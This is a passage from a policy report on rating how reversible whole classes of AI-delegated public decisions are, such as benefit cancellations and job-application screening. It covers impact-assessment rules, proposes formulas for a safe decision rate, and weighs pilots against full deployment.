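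This defence works best for the procedure that failed. If the office replaces the procedure and lets outsiders inspect the new one, the old mistakes become weaker evidence, and 78 months of suspicion would be too long. People may also stop trusting unrelated services. It may be reasonable to think less of one AI system because another failed, since models from different companies often make the same errors. But if someone wrongly accused over unemployment benefits then doesn't apply for free school meals, her family loses something it is entitled to, whether or not her suspicion is reasonable.

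Justified distrust also makes it harder for the office to put things right. If Dana throws the letter away because the last one was wrong, her distrust is reasonable, but she still gets nothing for the flat. The office can't fairly blame her for this and should count it among the consequences of its own mistake.

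## Rating the reversibility of a whole class

Before an office uses a model to handle benefit claims, somebody should assess how much harm the model's mistakes could do. Several governments now require or recommend such an assessment, which normally covers reversibility. But the officials rating reversibility may be picturing a single wrongly cancelled benefit that a caseworker notices the next morning.

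### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they start designing an automated decision system and again before they put it into use. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how the department manages that risk. A system's share of the risk points places it in one of four levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). A department that earns at least 80% of the points for managing risk can take 15% off its risk score.

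The level determines the safeguards. Under the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a system at Level I or II may decide without direct human involvement, while at Level III or IV a person must make the final decision. Requiring a human decision also implicitly limits volume. At Level III or IV, the invented benefits office, with its 200 caseworkers, would lose most of the speed it wanted from the model. Without this limit, a low rating lets the number of decisions grow.

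The section on impact, which has 20 questions and 52 of the 169 points, covers reversibility and duration. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording. Officials answer "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" with reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. They then choose how long the impacts could last, from brief to perpetual, and explain their choices in writing.

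The wording doesn't require departments to consider how soon anyone would notice a mistake or how many mistakes staff could correct at once. Departments are also told to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so one that doesn't know whether it could undo its decisions would presumably tick "reversible".

Reversibility used to be more prominent in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An earlier version, with 51 risk questions, distinguished its levels by reversibility and duration, from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". The 2024 changes to the directive describe the two levels in between as likely reversible and short-term, and as difficult to reverse and potentially ongoing, but also consider the type of technology, the people affected and the sensitivity of the data. The tool's current page also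 treats reversibility and duration as two factors among several. This is probably an improvement, since a class of decisions that merely looks reversible can now get a high rating for other reasons. But if a department underestimates how hard its decisions are to undo, the rating may still be too low unless its other answers make up for the error.

### How the questionnaire treats volume

In the 2025 wording, officials state what proportion of clients the system will apply to, in bands from "0 to 25%" to "100%". The bands don't show how many decisions the system will make. A licensing office that runs all of its 500 applications through a model would choose the top band. A national agency that uses one for a tenth of its ten million clients would choose the bottom band, although a fault there could affect up to a million people.

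The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does take scale into account in its guidance, which suggests that departments review their assessments more often when service volumes are high or the system affects many clients. This could shorten the detection delay if reviewers look at actual decisions, but not if they only reread the answers on the form.

Employment and Social Development Canada used machine learning to sort a backlog of old unemployment insurance claims that were due for recalculation. The model predicted whether recalculating a claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that staff could close the claims in the last group without recalculating them. In the department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this one-off project, officials rated the impacts reversible and brief. They reasoned that whether to recalculate each claim was "a one-time single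 decision", and that the claims were no longer active and didn't affect any others. They estimated that a claimant would lose C$300 (the median) or C$900 (the average) if the model wrongly closed a claim that was due an increase.

The department then planned to use a model for this work permanently, with about 300,000 recalculations arriving each year. In the later *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* from Employment and Social Development Canada, officials again ticked "reversible" and "brief", which added one point each. Their explanation described how the model would reduce the backlog. The one-off project had scored 27 points and was rated Level II. The permanent one scored 30 but was rated Level I, apparently because the questionnaire had changed, so it needed neither the peer review nor the public notice required at Level II. Neither version of the questionnaire had a scored question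 on the number of decisions, and the 300,000 figure appears only in the project description.

The rating may well be right. The sums are small, the claims are old, and the department had considered whether other decisions depended on them. Staff also check a random sample of the claims that the model expects not to change, and recalculate any claim when the client asks about it. But claimants may not know that a recalculation was due, so they have no reason to ask. If the model wrongly closed just 1% of 300,000 recalculations, each worth C$300, 3,000 people would be underpaid by a total of C$900,000 every year. Staff could correct any one of these errors in a working day. Whether they could find all 3,000 depends on the spot checks and the records, which the questionnaire covers in separate sections that don't affect the reversibility answer.

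Those other sections cover much of what an office would need. Departments get points for recording which version of the system made each decision, which would help staff list a faulty version's decisions. They state whether they have a way to provide the service if the system is unavailable for a long time, and whether the system exchanges data with others. The 2024 changes to the directive also require them to document complaints and cases where staff overrule the system, use these records to identify problems, and make sure that people can challenge a decision in good time. An office that took all this seriously would detect shared errors sooner than the department behind Robodebt did. But it wouldn't have to estimate how long a fault would run, how many past decisions its staff could reopen in a day, or how soon landlords, schools and other agencies would act on a wrong decision.

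### Europe's criterion and the rules for agents

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI uses that it lists as high-risk. Article 7 lets the European Commission change the list and sets out the factors it must weigh, including reversibility. Under the text adopted in 2024, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission must consider how easily people can correct or undo what the system brings about, given the "technical solutions" they have for doing so. It may not count an outcome as easy to undo if that outcome harms people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

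The exception would have helped Dana. If a wrong cancellation harms her rights, the Commission can't call it easily reversible just because a caseworker could undo it in ten minutes. The Commission also rates a whole kind of use, such as all systems that filter job applications. Article 7's other factors include how widely people use the system and whether it could harm many of them. In these respects, Article 7 comes closer to judging a class than Canada's questionnaire does.

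The criterion's weakness is that "technical solutions" can exist without the staff to apply them, and it sets no time limit. It also treats well-prepared and badly prepared offices alike. The Act lists systems that grant or reclaim public benefits as high-risk, whether an office has 20 reviewers or 2,000. This is sensible for a law that has to cover a whole continent, but a manager deciding what to delegate next year needs something more specific.

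Rules for AI agents usually single out irreversible actions. In June, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agents to its technical standard for government AI. The agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* lists human oversight measures, including real-time monitoring, human review at key stages, and ways for people to intervene in "irreversible or high-risk actions". Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority wants organisations to require human approval at important points such as "high-stakes or irreversible actions", and to audit this oversight regularly because people tend to trust automated systems too much.

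Such a checkpoint is valuable when an agent is about to wipe a database, but it does little about a long series of small changes. In Anthropic's sample, where 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, a check on irreversibility alone would have let about 992 of every 1,000 calls through. The Australian monitoring could still catch a shared error among those calls if somebody looks for patterns across them. But the list doesn't cover how many of the agent's past actions people could reverse once they had found such an error.

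### A rating for the class

An office could instead estimate what share of the wrong decisions it could correct in time if its system developed a fault. This *class rating* is a measure invented for this report. IT departments do something similar when they set a recovery time objective, the longest a system may be down after a failure, and practise restoring the system from backups to see whether they can meet that limit.

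Let $D$ again be the number of working days until the office stops the system, and $W$ the correction window. Suppose that the system makes $e$ wrong decisions a day, and that once it has stopped, staff can find and correct $c$ of them a day. The class rating is

$$R=\min\left(1,\ \frac{W}{D}\times\min\left(1,\frac{c}{e}\right)\right).$$

The first fraction is the share of mistakes recent enough to correct when the system stops. The second compares how fast staff correct these mistakes with how fast the windows for correcting them close. If staff are faster, they can correct every mistake whose window is still open. The class rating for the benefits office is 5.5% without a list and 46% with a complete one, matching the earlier backlog calculation. Both ratings are below 50%, so the class is collectively irreversible.

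The same formula gives the longest a fault can run before anyone suffers a lasting loss, which is

$$D^{*}=W\times\min\left(1,\frac{c}{e}\right).$$

For the benefits office, this *tolerable delay* is about seven working days without a list and 60 with one. It does not depend on the detection delay, so an office can calculate it before it knows how long its faults go unnoticed.

Decisions that depend on an earlier one can shorten the window for reversing its effects. If a school's software removes Dana's children from the free meals list overnight, the window for the meals is one day, even if she has 60 days before she loses the flat. An office should therefore rate each kind of loss separately, because an average would hide the differences between them. Money taken by mistake has a window of years and a rating close to 100%, as the Robodebt refunds showed, while the rating for lost homes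 could be 5%.

| Input | Where an office can find it before launch |
|---|---|
| Decisions per day | The business plan for the system |
| Files that staff can review per day | Present casework, and a decision about who can be spared |
| Correction window for each kind of loss | Legal deadlines, past complaints, and how soon others act on a decision |
| Files opened for each mistake found | A test of whether stored records would show which decisions were wrong |
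| Working days until the system stops | Past faults in similar systems, or a drill with planted errors |
| Share of people who reply in time | Response rates to earlier letters |

The rating is a percentage, so it should be reported with the number of wrong decisions. An office that undoes the harm from 90% of its 50,000 wrong decisions leaves 5,000 people with a loss, while one that undoes none of the harm from 20 leaves 20. The severity of the harm also needs to be judged separately, because the formula counts a missed newsletter and a lost home as one wrong decision each.

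### Spam, overpayments and job applications

Suppose a city council wants to delegate three kinds of decision to AI and is choosing where to start. One system would move suspected spam into a quarantine folder, which keeps messages for a month. Another would decide who had been overpaid benefits and send them notices demanding the money back. A third would reject job applications that don't meet the requirements for a post.

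A rater who pictures a single mistake, noticed the next morning, would find all three easy to undo. The recipient of a quarantined email can release it in seconds. A recruiter can return an applicant to the shortlist in two minutes. A caseworker can reverse an overpayment notice in half an hour by checking the claimant's income, withdrawing the demand and refunding anything already paid. On this view, the council would begin with spam, move on to job applications and leave the notices until last.

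To rate a whole class, the council also needs volumes, windows and delays. The figures below are invented but meant to be plausible for a large city.

| | Spam filter | Overpayment notices | Job applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing one decision | Seconds | Half an hour | Two minutes |
| Decisions per day | 10,000 messages quarantined | 200 notices | 100 applications |
| Reviewed per day after a fault | All of them, by software | 20 | 60 |
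| Correction window (working days) | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Delay until the stop (working days) | 10 | 40 | 130 |
| Class rating without a list | 50% | 15% | 9% |
| Class rating with a complete list | 50% | 100% | 15% |

The spam filter's mistakes are easier to reverse because it keeps suspected spam in a folder. Once the council has repaired the filter, software can run it again over every stored message and release the ones it wrongly held, so staff time hardly limits how many can be restored. The window is five days because most emails are of little use after a week, even though the folder keeps them for longer. If half the recipients retrieve their own messages in time, the council needs to restore only the others, and the overall share restored rises from 50% to 75%. A filter that deleted suspected spam immediately could be just as accurate but would have a rating of zero.

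Rating whole classes reverses the order, so the job rejections become harder to undo than the notices demanding money. Rejected applicants don't see the shortlist, so they rarely learn that they should have been on it, and managers see only the applicants who got through. A fault in the screening could easily last for months while competent people fill every post. The council also has little time to correct a rejection, since it can't offer an interview for a job it has already given to someone else. People who receive a wrong demand for money know what they earned and can complain, and two months may pass before the demand does them any harm that a refund wouldn't repair.

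If the council goes by class ratings and has no list, it will start with spam, followed by the notices and then the applications. With a complete list, the notices move ahead of spam. The council still shouldn't necessarily start with the notices, because a wrongly demanded £3,000 does more harm than a missed email and the council may not be able to list its mistakes. In both cases, the applications drop from second place to last. The estimate of two minutes to undo a rejection was correct, but it applies only if somebody notices the mistake while the post is still open.

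### When the inputs are guesses

One objection is that the council has no experience with these systems and has made the numbers up. A manager who wants to delegate the job applications could get a rating of 80% without a list by entering a delay of 15 days instead of 130. Rating single decisions requires less guessing.

The council knows most of the inputs, including how many applications it receives, how long it takes to fill a post and how many recruiters it employs. The error rate doesn't matter without a list, as in the benefits office. The main uncertainties are the delay and whether anyone could identify the wrong decisions afterwards.

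The other part is to try a wide range of values and see which conclusions change. Suppose the council might take 20 to 130 working days to find and stop a fault in the notices, and 60 to 260 to find and stop one in the screening. It might have half or twice as many reviewers as planned. Assume no more than 5% of the notices are wrong.

| Class rating | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Notices, without a list | 2% | 60% |
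| Notices, with a complete list | 46% | 100% |
| Applications, without a list | 2% | 33% |
| Applications, with a complete list | 8% | 33% |

The rating for the job applications stays well below one half throughout. More recruiters can't raise it, because no number of recruiters could help people whose posts are gone. Only stopping the system sooner would raise it, and the council would have to do so within 40 working days to reach one half.

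The council can check whether that is realistic. By the earlier calculation, auditors must read about 1,400 decisions to have a good chance of noticing a rise in the error rate from 2% to 3%. If recruiters read 20 rejected or accepted applications a day, this takes 70 working days, so the rating can't be above 29%. To finish in 40 days they would have to read 35 a day. At five minutes each, that is almost three hours of work, or about a third of the time it would take to read all the applications without the model. If the council decides the checking is worth that time, it should subtract it from the savings it expects. A bigger fault would show up sooner, but the manager's 15 days would require either a very obvious fault or recruiters who check nearly everything.

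The conclusion about the notices depends heavily on whether the council can list the wrong ones. Without a list, the rating reaches half only if the council doubles its reviewers and stops the fault within 24 days. With a list, the council can restore half or more even with half the planned staff, as long as it stops the system within 120 days. So before launch, the council would learn more from testing whether it could make such a list than from arguing about how many caseworkers to keep in reserve. For example, somebody could plant 50 errors of one kind in a copy of the records and see whether a colleague can extract them. The colleague may well fail if the model's inputs include free text from claimants' letters.

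The order of the last two classes is less certain than their ratings in the first table suggest. If the council has a complete list for the notices, they rate as more reversible than the applications at every value in these ranges. Without any lists, and with the planned number of reviewers, the notices rate as more reversible only if a fault in the screening takes more than twice as long to stop as a fault in the notices. That seems likely, given how little rejected applicants know, but a council with many angry claimants and a director who ignores them could take just as long to stop a fault in the notices, and Australia's officials took more than three years to stop theirs.

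The spam filter's rating is the most uncertain. If emails stay useful for three to 20 working days, and the council takes two to 30 to stop a fault, the rating can be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Spam is still a good place to start because a missed email seldom does much harm, and the council should give that as its reason instead of relying on the spam folder. Missing a message with a deadline, such as a tenant's appeal against eviction, can do more harm, so the council could exempt the inbox that receives those messages.

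## Setting the order and pace of delegation

The council's class ratings would rise if it hired more reviewers, audited more of the models' decisions or gave people notice before a decision took effect. Whether people can undo a class of decisions therefore depends partly on how an organisation delegates it. An office that couldn't undo a model's mistakes if the model made every decision may still be able to use it for a smaller number.

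### A safe rate

Suppose that an office always stops a faulty model within $T$ working days of the first wrong decision, that the correction window is $W$ working days, and that staff can review $C$ cases a day. If the model makes $r$ decisions a day, staff have at most $rT$ cases to review when it stops, which takes them $rT/C$ days. The first window closes $W-T$ days after the stop. Staff will therefore review every case in time if $T$ is below $W$ and

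$$r\le\frac{C(W-T)}{T}.$$

In the invented benefits office, $C$ is 2,400 and $W$ is 60. If the office stops a fault within 20 days, the limit is 4,800 decisions a day. The model would make 96,000 decisions before the stop, and staff would finish reviewing them 40 days later, just as the first window closes. The office wanted to give the model 20,000 claims a day, so it could hand over just under a quarter of them.

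Staff could handle more cases if they reviewed them strictly in date order, because later decisions have later deadlines. The limit would then rise to $CW/T$, or 7,200 a day. The tolerable delay in the class rating assumes this order. The lower limit lets staff start with the tenants closest to eviction.

The limit falls quickly as the delay grows. It is 12,000 a day if the office stops a fault within 10 days, 2,400 if it takes 30 and 1,200 if it takes 40. From 60 days on there is no safe rate, since the first people affected run out of time before the office stops the model. Even then, a lower volume means fewer people lose their homes.

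Slowing the model down can also lengthen the delay if auditors keep checking the same share of claims. Auditors who need 1,400 cases to notice a fault can collect them in 14 days by checking 100 a day, and accepting the finding and switching the model off takes another six days. Those 100 checks cover 0.5% of 20,000 daily claims, but about 2% of 4,800. If the auditors still checked only 0.5% after the model slowed to 4,800 claims a day, they would need 58 days to collect the cases. The total delay would then be 64 days, longer than the correction window, so no rate would be safe.

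### Which class to hand over next

The city council can use the same calculation to put its three classes in order. With 20 reviews a day, a window of 60 days and a delay of 40, and no list of which overpayment notices are wrong, the limit is ten notices a day, far below the planned 200. If the council had a complete list, and no more than one notice in 20 were wrong, it would need to review at most one in 20, and the limit would rise to exactly 200. The council should therefore find out whether it can make such a list before it delegates the notices in full.

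There is no safe rate for the job applications, because the council would take 130 days to stop a fault and has only 20 days to correct a rejection. To collect 1,400 audits in 20 days, recruiters would have to read 70 of the 100 applications that arrive each day. The council would do better to let the model put people forward for interview and have recruiters read everyone else's application. This saves less time, but a fault in the model could no longer cause a rejection.

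The spam filter has no safe rate either, but the council can still start there if it accepts that some people will miss a message.

Classes of decisions that share reviewers also share a limit on how many cases can be reviewed in time. Suppose the benefits office adds a second class, run by the same model, and gives each class 4,800 decisions a day. One fault in the model could leave staff with 192,000 cases to review when they can review only 96,000 in time. Unless the office adds reviewers for the new class, it has to lower the volume of the old one.

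### Safeguards and what they change

A staged rollout keeps $r$ low while the office learns how quickly it notices faults and how many cases its staff can review. It might start with 500 claims a day and move to 2,000 only after staff have caught and corrected some planted errors. Until then, the office forgoes most of the savings. If CrowdStrike had sent its faulty file to 1% of its customers first, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

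Regulators and AI companies already use limited releases. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, note that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted "sandboxes", in which firms try products on a few users, since Britain introduced them in 2015. They also cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group first. These examples show that organisations are willing to start small, but not how much harm this prevented. The limit also has to cover the number of decisions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of transactions by AI agents that haven't yet earned trust, but such a cap wouldn't prevent 52,000 cancellations of £600 each.

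A delay before a decision takes effect adds to $W$. If the benefits office waited 20 days before carrying out each cancellation, the limit would rise from 4,800 to 7,200 a day, but the office would pay 20 more days of benefits to people who weren't entitled to them. The delay does little unless claimants know about it. Michigan's claimants had 30 days to protest, but many never saw the notice. A letter that reaches claimants can also shorten $T$, because some of them will object before they lose anything.

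Expiry dates limit $T$. The office could let the model's authority lapse every ten days unless a named official has read the audit results and renews it. The director then has to sign for the model to continue, so a critic inside the office doesn't have to persuade a reluctant director to stop it. But the director may come to sign without reading the results, and a fault that begins just before a renewal will barely show in them. An office that wants to stop faults within 20 days should therefore renew more often than every 20 days.

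Tomašev and colleagues propose permissions that last only as long as the task, and automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's permissions when monitoring flags unusual behaviour. They don't test either measure. False alarms can also trigger automatic stops. An office that runs the earlier audit test every 14 days, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, will stop a sound model about once a year.

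The trigger for a stop matters too. Tomašev and colleagues would let software reassign a failed task automatically if the failure is reversible, and call in a person or end the task if the failure is irreversible and critical. A caseworker can reverse Dana's cancellation, so under this rule the software might pass her claim to another copy of the same model.

Full records raise $C$, because staff can skip the files that the fault can't have affected. If the records let them rule out half the files, the limit doubles to 9,600 a day. The office has to store the inputs and the model version for every decision, so it holds more personal data for longer, which makes a leak more harmful. The contrast between the tariff refunds and the Dutch childcare benefits is good evidence for keeping full records.

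Rehearsing a reversal saves time that the formula ignores, since it assumes that staff start reviewing as soon as the model stops. If they need $L$ days to prepare, the limit falls to

$$\frac{C(W-T-L)}{T}.$$

With 20 days of preparation, the benefits office's safe rate is 2,400 a day instead of 4,800. The American customs agency opened its refund program about 40 working days after the Supreme Court's ruling. If the benefits office took that long to prepare, its safe rate would be zero.

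In a rehearsal, the office could plant 500 wrong decisions in a copy of its records and time how long staff take to find and correct them. If all 200 caseworkers spend a day on this, they postpone 2,400 reviews or other cases. They also learn whether the correction procedure works or erases other people's later changes, as some procedures tested for *Can You Undo It?* did.

Keeping trained staff preserves $C$ and also affects $T$, because a director who has nobody to take over will hesitate to stop the model. With 100 reviewers instead of 200, the limit falls to 2,400. Keeping 200 of the 1,667 caseworkers needed to do all the work by hand means giving up about 12% of the savings on wages. The office could keep them in practice by sending them a random tenth of new claims, which would occupy 167 of the 200 and let the office compare their decisions with the model's. But once the model stops,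 the same people can't both review old claims and decide new ones.

The evidence that people lose skills when AI assists them is weak, but an office may keep too few staff even if their skills last. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which private organisations and society both benefit from AI assistance and value people who can handle unfamiliar problems. The organisations value these people less than society does, because some of the benefit goes to others. If AI use erodes this ability, the organisations adopt more AI than is best for society. This conclusion follows from the assumption about what organisations value, which seems plausible for an office that doesn't pay for the homes its claimants lose.

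Money set aside for redress doesn't enter the formula directly, but it covers cases in which the office misses its targets. Suppose the model decides 4,800 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, and the office takes 40 days to stop it instead of 20. Of the 3,840 people wronged, staff would reach 960 too late. At £5,000 for each lost home, the office would owe £4.8 million. Paying some of this money within days could also lengthen $W$, much as Chicago's emergency payments kept some callers out of homeless shelters. But money held in reserve can't be spent on anything else, and managers may start to treat compensation as a substitute for correcting mistakes.

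Using more than one decision procedure divides $r$. If two models each decide half the claims and never fail together, each can decide 4,800 a day, or 9,600 in total. The real gain would be smaller because models from different companies often make the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. Giving both models some of the same claims may shorten $T$, since a sudden rise in disagreements is a warning. But the office has to pay for and audit two systems, and explain to claimants with identical circumstances why they got different answers.

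| Safeguard | Term it changes | Limit per day in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the basic case | | 4,800 |
| Staged rollout | $r$ | 4,800, approached in steps |
| 20-day delay before cancellations | $W$ | 7,200 |
| Expiry dates that bring the stop forward to day 10 | $T$ | 12,000 |
| Records that rule out half the files | $C$ | 9,600 |
| Rehearsal | Avoids lost time before review starts | 2,400 without it, if preparation takes 20 days |
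| Trained staff | $C$, and probably $T$ | 2,400 with half the staff |
| Money for redress | None directly; fast payments lengthen $W$ | 4,800 |
| Two independent procedures | $r$ for each procedure | 9,600 in total |

The safeguards multiply each other's effect. An office that stops faults within ten days, delays cancellations by 20 days and can rule out half the files has a limit of 33,600 decisions a day, well above the 20,000 it wanted to delegate. In the worked example, the same model and claims left 49,120 people without help. But the office would have to be confident in its estimates, because if it took 25 days to stop a fault instead of ten, the limit would fall to 10,560.

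### Option value

A small start also lets the office learn about the model before it commits itself. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea that keeping a choice open has value in itself when an action can't be undone and more information is on the way. Claude Henry described a similar "irreversibility effect" the same year. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) illustrates the idea with a piece of land that the owner can develop now or next year, when the owner will know whether it is worth more undeveloped. An owner who decides now using the average of the possible outcomes will undervalue waiting.

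Suppose an office can delegate its work to a model but can't undo the delegation, and there is a 20% chance that the model is flawed. If the office delegates everything at once, it gains 10 units in each of two periods if the model is sound and loses 30 in each if it is flawed. The office could instead delegate a tenth of the work in the first period and find out whether the model is sound. If it is, the office gains 1 unit in the first period, then delegates everything and gains 10 in the second. If the model is flawed, the office loses 6 in total.

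| Choice | If sound | If flawed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate fully now | +20 | −60 | 4 |
| Pilot with a tenth of the work | +11 | −6 | 7.6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then delegate fully | +10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait, learn whether it is sound, then decide | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Delegating fully at once is worth 4 units. Waiting is worth 2 units if the office ignores what it might learn, and 8 if it expects to learn the answer by waiting. It would therefore delegate at once in the first case and wait in the second. The 6-unit difference between the two values of waiting is the *option value*.

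Caution isn't always best, even when an action is irreversible. If the chance of a flaw is below one in seven, delegating fully now beats the pilot. At 10%, for example, full delegation is worth 12 and the pilot 9.3. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's statement that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which people then weigh against the costs as usual.

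The choice between a pilot and waiting depends on how the office can learn. In the example, waiting is worth slightly more than the pilot only because the information arrives without effort, perhaps from another office that has tried the model. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish this from cases in which people can learn only by acting, such as drilling exploratory wells to see whether there is oil under the seabed. In those cases, the argument for taking some action is stronger. The benefits office can learn something without affecting anyone by running the model on last year's claims, but this won't show how claimants and landlords respond to its letters.

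*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies choosing whether to deploy an AI system, pilot it or wait. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, assumes that a company can abandon a pilot and lose only what it spent. A benefits office's pilot makes decisions about real people, so the harm to them also counts against running it.

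The table also makes the optimistic assumption that the pilot reveals every flaw. If the pilot missed the flaw, the office would delegate everything in the second period and lose 33 in all. The pilot remains the better choice only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of finding the flaw. That chance is easy to reach for an error that shows up in individual decisions, since a pilot with 2,000 claims a day supplies the 1,400 cases for an audit on its first day. But a flaw that affects one claim in 10,000 would turn up only once a week, and a pilot couldn't show what happens when thousands of tenants fall behind on their rent at the same time.

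### The case for going faster

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that delay can be the wrong response to uncertainty about harm. He assumes that the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of possible uses in which people have adopted AI, so adopting it in a tenth of uses gives a one-in-ten chance of noticing. On this assumption, the pilot in the example is worth 2.7, less than the 4 from delegating fully. If society can reverse adoption, Gans finds that it should adopt either fully or not at all. Full adoption can be right even if the expected harm is somewhat larger than the expected benefit, because people learn about harms sooner.

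If adoption can't be reversed, the conclusion changes, and Gans finds that a partial start can be best. In the example, if the office could switch a flawed model off after the first period and lose nothing more, full delegation would be worth 10 and a pilot that revealed every flaw 8.2, so the office should delegate fully at once. An office that looks only at single decisions will think it is in this position. But if its past decisions are collectively irreversible, most of the harm may remain after the switch-off, and the values move back towards 4 for full delegation and 7.6 for the pilot. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while people can still limit the damage.

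Guerreiro and colleagues argue that AI developers left to themselves will test too little, because they don't bear all the harm their products cause and may be too optimistic about it. They are responding to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whom they quote as saying in a 2025 interview that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, and after a trial choose between wider release and withdrawal.

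Other economists favour gradual adoption for everyone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that if the damage from a technology is large and grows with its productivity, faster progress can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume that people learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, and that nobody can scale it back. They prove that a cap on how fast its use may grow, adjusted as information arrives, gives the best guarantee against bad outcomes. In their model, firms are more willing to take risks than society is, so society should let a firm go slower than the cap if it wants to, while the cap stops firms that want to go faster.

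Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say how high the cap should be. They concede that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments seems premature in hindsight, because developers went on to learn a great deal without causing significant harm. They model a regulator and a whole technology, so for a single office their result supports a limit that moves, but not any particular number.

In *Metis AI*, Li (2026) argues that people should keep the lead in some work however good the models become. Li lists five features that make computer work unsuitable for automation, including irreversible consequences and the need for an accountable person, and gives judges' sentences and cancer treatment as examples. Keeping people in the lead protects against individually grave decisions, but it may also leave people with slow or inaccurate human decisions, which can be just as irreversible.

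### What delay costs

Suppose the benefits office's caseworkers get 4% of claims wrong and a sound model gets 2% wrong. If the office gives the model only 4,800 of the 20,000 daily claims, caseworkers make 304 more mistakes a day on the rest than the model would have made. That adds up to 76,000 more mistakes in a year of 250 working days, and some of the people affected lose their homes too.

The cap also protects some people from a lasting loss. If a fault adds 400 wrong decisions a day at full volume and the office stops it within 20 days, 5,120 people get help too late. With a one-in-five chance of such a fault each year, the cap prevents about 1,000 of these losses a year on average. The cap therefore does more harm than good if more than about 1.3% of the caseworkers' extra mistakes cause a lasting loss.

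The result depends on how much more accurate the model is than the caseworkers and how quickly the office can stop a fault. If the model's error rate is only 0.1 percentage points lower, the cap causes 3,800 extra mistakes a year, and more than a quarter of them would have to cause a lasting loss for the cap to do more harm than good. If the office needed 130 days to stop a fault, the cap would prevent about 39,500 lasting losses per fault. An office that knows neither its model's accuracy nor its own delay has good reason to start with a cap, but it should measure both and raise the cap as soon as the results allow.

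Human offices also repeat shared errors, sometimes for much longer than any model has run. Some of the British pension errors dated back to 1985. By the safe-rate formula, a procedure whose faults last for decades has no safe rate, yet offices don't limit how many claims their staff may decide. It would be fairer to rate human and model procedures the same way. A pilot can help, because a disagreement between the model and the caseworkers may reveal a mistake in the staff manual.

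A cap may also stay in place after the reasons for it have gone. Staff who fear for their jobs may want to keep it, and officials get more blame for a new system's mistakes than for familiar ones. Gans cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law, which suggests that even the prospect of stricter rules can hold back a technology. The office can reduce the risk of an outdated cap by publishing how it calculates the cap. When audits and drills show that the office now stops faults within ten days, the cap rises from 4,800 to 12,000 without anyone having to campaign for it.
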